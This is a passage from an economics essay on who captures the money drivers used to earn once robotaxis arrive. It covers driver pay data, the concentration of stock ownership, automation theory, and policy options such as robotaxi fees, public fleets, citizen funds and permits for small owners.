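The developer has to cover its costs out of the money it receives. If development costs $3 billion a year, as guessed earlier, even the company that does everything would lose money with 20,000 cars. For now, the money that drivers would have earned goes to engineers, equipment suppliers and lenders. With 120,000 cars, most of the $11.61 or $15.61 would be profit.

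Depot workers and remote staff also get some of the money. Cleaning, repairs and remote help cost about $1.35 a ride, but part of that pays for tires and parts, so wages fall from around $10 a ride to perhaps $1. Some of the work may cost more than companies expect. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes the researcher Leah Kaplan's warning that it is easy to forget what drivers provided besides driving.

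### Why the driving system is the scarce part

Money is available to buy cars, and car-rental groups compete to run depots. But very few companies can supply a system that drives without anyone aboard, so they can demand most of the surplus. The personal-computer industry divided its profits in a similar way. Dozens of companies assembled computers on thin margins, while Microsoft and Intel earned far more by supplying the parts that were hard to replace.

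Waymo's dealings with Uber are the best current evidence on who receives the money drivers used to earn. Riders in Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, but Waymo plans to open its own app there in early 2028, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The Morningstar analyst Martin Szumski writes in *Uber Earnings* (2026) that Waymo has increasingly entered new cities alone, which makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis itself. Uber would then supply the capital because it lacks the software.

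The driving system may not stay scarce. Uber has more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, and if five of them could drive equally well in the same city, they would have to compete on price. If anyone could also add cars, fares would fall toward cost, and riders would get the money. A cost of $4.39 for a four-mile ride is about $1.10 a mile. Gridwise (2026) cites S&P Global projections that robotaxis will probably need prices near $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 for human-driven rides.

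If a city capped the number of cars while developers competed, the owners of the permitted cars would gain instead.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

Robotaxis can cost drivers money by lowering hourly pay, reducing the hours of work available, or pushing some drivers out. Ride-hailing drivers respond to pay much more than most workers do. Hall cites an estimate that the median driver's labor supply has an elasticity of 1.92, compared with a more typical 0.31, so a 1 percent fall in pay leads the driver to work 1.92 percent fewer hours. If robotaxis took 15 percent of drivers' hours, pay would fall by about 8 percent with an elasticity of 1.92 and by 41 percent with an elasticity of 0.31. Most of the loss should therefore come from fewer drivers and fewer hours, so steady hourly pay is weak evidence that drivers are unharmed.

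According to Gridwise's January release, trips per hour fell 5.32 percent from 2024 to 2025 in the five robotaxi cities it studied and 2.56 percent nationwide. Gross hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but rose about 2 percent nationwide.

Gridwise's later comparison, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, is more favorable to drivers. In San Francisco, the typical platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip over the two years to the second quarter of 2026, while the typical fare stayed at $16.95. Drivers there earned 16 percent more per quarter. This is consistent with the earlier fall in hourly pay, since drivers may have worked longer hours or pay may have recovered in 2026.

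According to Gridwise, the typical fee as a share of the fare fell by nearly half in San Francisco over those two years and by more than a quarter in Atlanta. It fell by about 18 percent in Austin, 13 percent in Phoenix and 3 percent in Los Angeles. In the rest of the country it rose by about 7 percent.

One explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up part of their fee to keep drivers, which Maryland Smith Research sees as the advantage of Uber's business model. They have had less need to do this where they face no robotaxis. Nationally in 2025, riders paid nearly 10 percent more, platform fees per trip rose more than 33 percent, and driver pay rose 3.6 percent, according to Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026).

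Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes. At the start of 2026, for example, California cut the insurance that ride-hailing companies must carry. But Los Angeles has the same law as San Francisco, and the platforms' fee barely moved there. Drivers have also fared worst in Los Angeles, where they have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

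Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports a YipitData estimate that robotaxis took 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and 16 percent in Phoenix. If drivers had carried those rides and kept 42 percent of the fare, they would have taken home about $6 more for every $100 that riders spent on ride-hailing. That is an upper estimate, because some people ride more once Waymo is available.

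In Atlanta, the drivers' union reports lower pay and longer waits since Waymo's service began in June 2025. It has no combined figures, only screenshots and anecdotes from its members, and it accepts that gas and insurance costs may have played a part. Uber's CEO, Dara Khosrowshahi, says the company's drivers in Atlanta and Austin are making more money, and also that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers there.

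Both of his statements could be true even if drivers as a group earn less. Uber had 55,248 drivers in the Chicago region in a typical month of 2024, but 120,950 people drove for it at some point that year. With that much turnover, a company can shrink its workforce quickly by recruiting less, without dismissing anyone. The remaining drivers could then earn more, and the average would leave out the people the company didn't recruit. Uber gave HR&A monthly driver counts for three cities, so it could settle the question by publishing the same counts for Atlanta and Austin.

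Besides their pay, drivers lose a way to make up for falling income from other work. Hall cites research in which ride-hailing income replaced 73 percent of what people lost when earnings from their main job fell. A depot job with fixed shifts is of little use to someone who wants to drive for only three months after a layoff.

### What riders have gained

So far, riders have gained a new kind of ride more than lower fares. In San Francisco, the typical fare for a human-driven ride hasn't changed in two years, and Waymo charges more than its human-driven rivals.

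Waymo's customers are also a small group. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026 and found that only a small minority used driverless ride-hailing. Everyone else gains only if fares fall. A drop from $3.25 to $1 a mile would save $9 on a four-mile trip, so competition between developers matters more to riders than who owns the cars.

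### Concentrated firms and concentrated wealth

Who receives the profits from robotaxis is a separate question from how many firms sell rides. A monopoly owned in equal shares by every citizen would score 10,000 on the Herfindahl index, the maximum, and add nothing to inequality. If ten thousand equally sized fleets competed instead, each owned by one millionaire, the index would be 1, but inequality would rise a good deal.

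Waymo's profits, when it has any, will go mostly to Alphabet's shareholders. Millions of people own Alphabet stock, many of them through index funds. But Americans own very different amounts of stock. In the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts for 2025, the richest 1 percent of households held about half of all shares and mutual funds, and the bottom half held about 1 percent. If $100 of Waymo profit reached American households in those proportions, they would divide it like this:

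| Households by wealth | Amount |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | $50 |
| Next 9 percent | $37 |
| Next 40 percent | $12 |
| Bottom half | $1 |

A household in the top 1 percent would get about 2,500 times as much as one in the bottom half. The true division is somewhat more even, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, and foreign investors would also take part of the $100. Still, drivers' pay goes to people who need to work for it. In Chicago, the average Uber driver grossed $659 in a week, so if all 55,248 monthly drivers worked every week, they would gross $1.9 billion a year. Shareholders would receive the same money in proportion to what they already own.

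Votes in Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, are more concentrated than claims on its profits. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In early 2025 their Class B shares were about 6 percent of the company's stock but gave them just over half of the votes. An index fund's customers can share in Waymo's profits but have no say over whether Waymo sells cars to small owners or licenses its system to a city.

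### Automation and the return on wealth

In economists' usual long-run model of automation, workers get the gains. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people save more to buy them. The extra machines push the return on savings back down while wages rise.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) assumes that fortunes sometimes end, for example when heirs spend them. Total savings therefore don't grow enough to bring the return on wealth all the way back down after automation raises it. The return stays permanently higher, and wages may stagnate.

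A small rise in the return on capital can greatly increase the number of very large fortunes. Suppose fortunes grow 2 percent a year faster than average income, and each has a 4 percent chance every year of ending and starting again from an ordinary level. The share of fortunes more than x times that level is then x^(−0.04/0.02), or 1/x², so one in 10,000 is more than 100 times the ordinary level. If fortunes instead grow 2.5 percent a year faster than average income, the share is 1/x^1.6, and about six in 10,000 are that large.

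Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), focus more on who owns what remains scarce. When machines that replace workers become cheap to copy, the gains go to inventors and to owners of things that can't be copied, such as land. Workers could still gain if the government taxed some of those gains and gave them the money, or shortened the inventors' exclusive rights. In the robotaxi fare, for example, the easily copied car earns 48 cents and the driving system, which is hard to copy, earns the rest.

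Trammell and Patel take the argument furthest in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate when its return exceeds economic growth. Trammell and Patel think this was a poor guide to the past, because machines needed workers, so more machines meant higher wages and lower returns. They expect it to become true once machines can replace nearly all labor. The wealth gap between those who save more and those who save less would then widen indefinitely. With a 10 percent return, a family that saves 80 percent of its income grows its wealth by 8 percent a year, and one that saves half grows it by 5 percent. The ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's doubles about every 25 years. Trammell and Patel therefore favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid it by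 moving their money abroad.

Critics dispute several steps of this argument. Some expect people to keep paying for human work, such as care, teaching and live performance, so that wages keep a large share of income. Others accept the prediction about income shares but care more about living standards, which could rise for everyone even as the gap between the rich and everyone else widens. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that human owners would keep their property and their control of the machines in such a world, which both sides tend to assume. Another objection is that taxing capital slows the investment that would make everyone richer, though this is a weaker objection to taxing profits that come from scarcity than to taxing the ordinary return on a car.

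Robotaxis can test only part of this theory. They are good evidence on how one industry divides the money once a machine does the work, and on whether pay or employment falls first. They can't show what happens to the return on wealth, because all the robotaxis in the United States are worth about $1 billion at $150,000 each, far too little to affect it.

Robotaxi data also can't show what workers would earn if machines took many kinds of job at once. A Portland driver who gives up Uber can stock shelves in a warehouse, where HR&A found that full-time workers earned 30 cents an hour more than full-time drivers did after costs. The region has about 26,900 such jobs and 4,300 Uber drivers. That alternative limits how much a driver can lose. Trammell and Patel describe a world where machines have taken the warehouse jobs too, so drivers no longer have that alternative.

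### Fees and taxes

Atlanta's drivers want a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants. Waymo has more than 200 cars there. If 200 cars each gave 24 rides a day, a $1 fee would raise about $1.75 million a year. Waymo has offered a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, which is more than the fee would raise in 11 years at that rate. Unlike the one-time fund, though, the fee would raise more money as the fleet grew.

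Hall reports that passengers bear most of the cost of ordinary ride-hailing taxes, because drivers quit if their pay falls. If a fee applied only to robotaxis, the companies running them would have to absorb much of it while human drivers still set the going fare, because riders would switch to human drivers if robotaxi fares rose. Riders would pay the fee once the human drivers were gone.

A mileage tax would also discourage empty driving. At 10 cents a mile, the tax on a Waymo ride in California would be about 80 cents, nearly half of it for miles driven without a passenger. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, argues for rules on congestion and pollution that distort people's choice of transport as little as possible. By that standard, a mileage tax should cover private cars too, or it will push some riders back into them.

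None of these charges taxes the surplus directly. A yearly tax on each vehicle targets it worst, since the tax falls first on the title holder, who earns 48 cents a ride. A tax on the developer's profit targets it best, because a company that already charges as much as it can has no reason to raise its price when the government takes part of the profit. But that profit is hard to find, because Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's results separately, developers may lose money for years, and a software company can license its system from a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

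### Public and cooperative fleets

A city that owns its fleet gets only as much of the surplus as it can bargain for. It would do best to ask several developers to bid, and it could use its share to lower fares instead of keeping it as profit.

The case for public fleets is strongest in the transit services that cost the most per passenger. Hall found that on-demand public services, mainly door-to-door transport for people with disabilities, cost a median of $49.33 per passenger in 2024, compared with a median Uber or Lyft fare of $15.99. A robotaxi could carry some of those passengers for far less, though others need a wheelchair ramp or a person to help them to the door. The same case can't be made for busy routes, and only 8 percent of American transit trips are on systems that cost more per passenger than an Uber.

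The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing app owned by its drivers, began selling rides in New York in 2021. A cooperative of robotaxi owners would have a harder job, because it could run its own app but would still have to license the driving system. It could, however, bargain for a lower license fee on behalf of 1,000 cars, which no single owner can do.

### Funds for citizens

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money, and Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. A government could hold stakes in AI and robotaxi companies the same way and pay everyone a dividend.

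A fund that owned only robotaxi shares would pay very little. A tenth of Waymo, at its February valuation of $126 billion, is worth $12.6 billion, or about $37 for each American. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get $1.48. At the same rate, a tenth of every listed American company would pay each person about $700 a year, if those companies are worth $60 trillion together. A fund therefore makes more sense as insurance against automation in general than as a response to driverless cars.

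To create a public fund that holds shares in these companies, the government would have to buy the shares with taxes or borrowing, or require companies to hand them over in exchange for a permit. The permit requirement would burden small developers most. A fund also spreads income without necessarily spreading control. If it held Alphabet's Class C shares, which have no votes, the founders would keep as much control as they have now.

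### Permits for small owners

For decades, New York reserved about 40 percent of its taxi medallions for people who could own only one, and expected them to drive the cab themselves. The rule kept many small owners in business, but it also gave them an asset whose price depended on the city's limit on cabs.

If a permit adds R dollars a year to its owner's income and investors want a return of i, the permit sells for about R/i. At 5 percent, a $1 million medallion has to bring in $50,000 a year to cover the interest. Early owners, who had paid little, kept the gain from scarcity. Later buyers paid for that gain in the purchase price, so they earned roughly what an ordinary driver earns and had the debt as well. Lenders offered loans on which drivers paid mostly interest, and the city, which auctioned new medallions, also gained from high prices.

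When ride-hailing got around the limit, owners' income fell but they still owed the debt. After protests that included a hunger strike, the city and the largest lender agreed in 2021 to cut many loans to $170,000, with payments of about $1,122 a month over 20 years. The city guaranteed the reduced loans, so taxpayers took on part of the risk of a policy meant to help small owners.

Unlike taxi owners, owners of robotaxi permits could lose the permits' value to the developer of the driving system. In the example of the $20 fare, a permit for one car would bring in about $101,600 a year if the driving system were free, and would sell for about $2 million at a 5 percent return. If a single developer charged its maximum of $11.61 a ride, it would collect the whole gain from the city's limit on permits, and the permit would be worth nothing. *Regulating Robotaxis* recommends open entry and a ban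 on contracts that lock people in, which would keep fares down but not protect small owners. A city that still wanted to reserve permits for small owners would need several competing driving systems or a cap on the license fee. It could avoid a second debt crisis by renting out permits for a few years at a time, so that owners would not have to borrow a million dollars to buy one.
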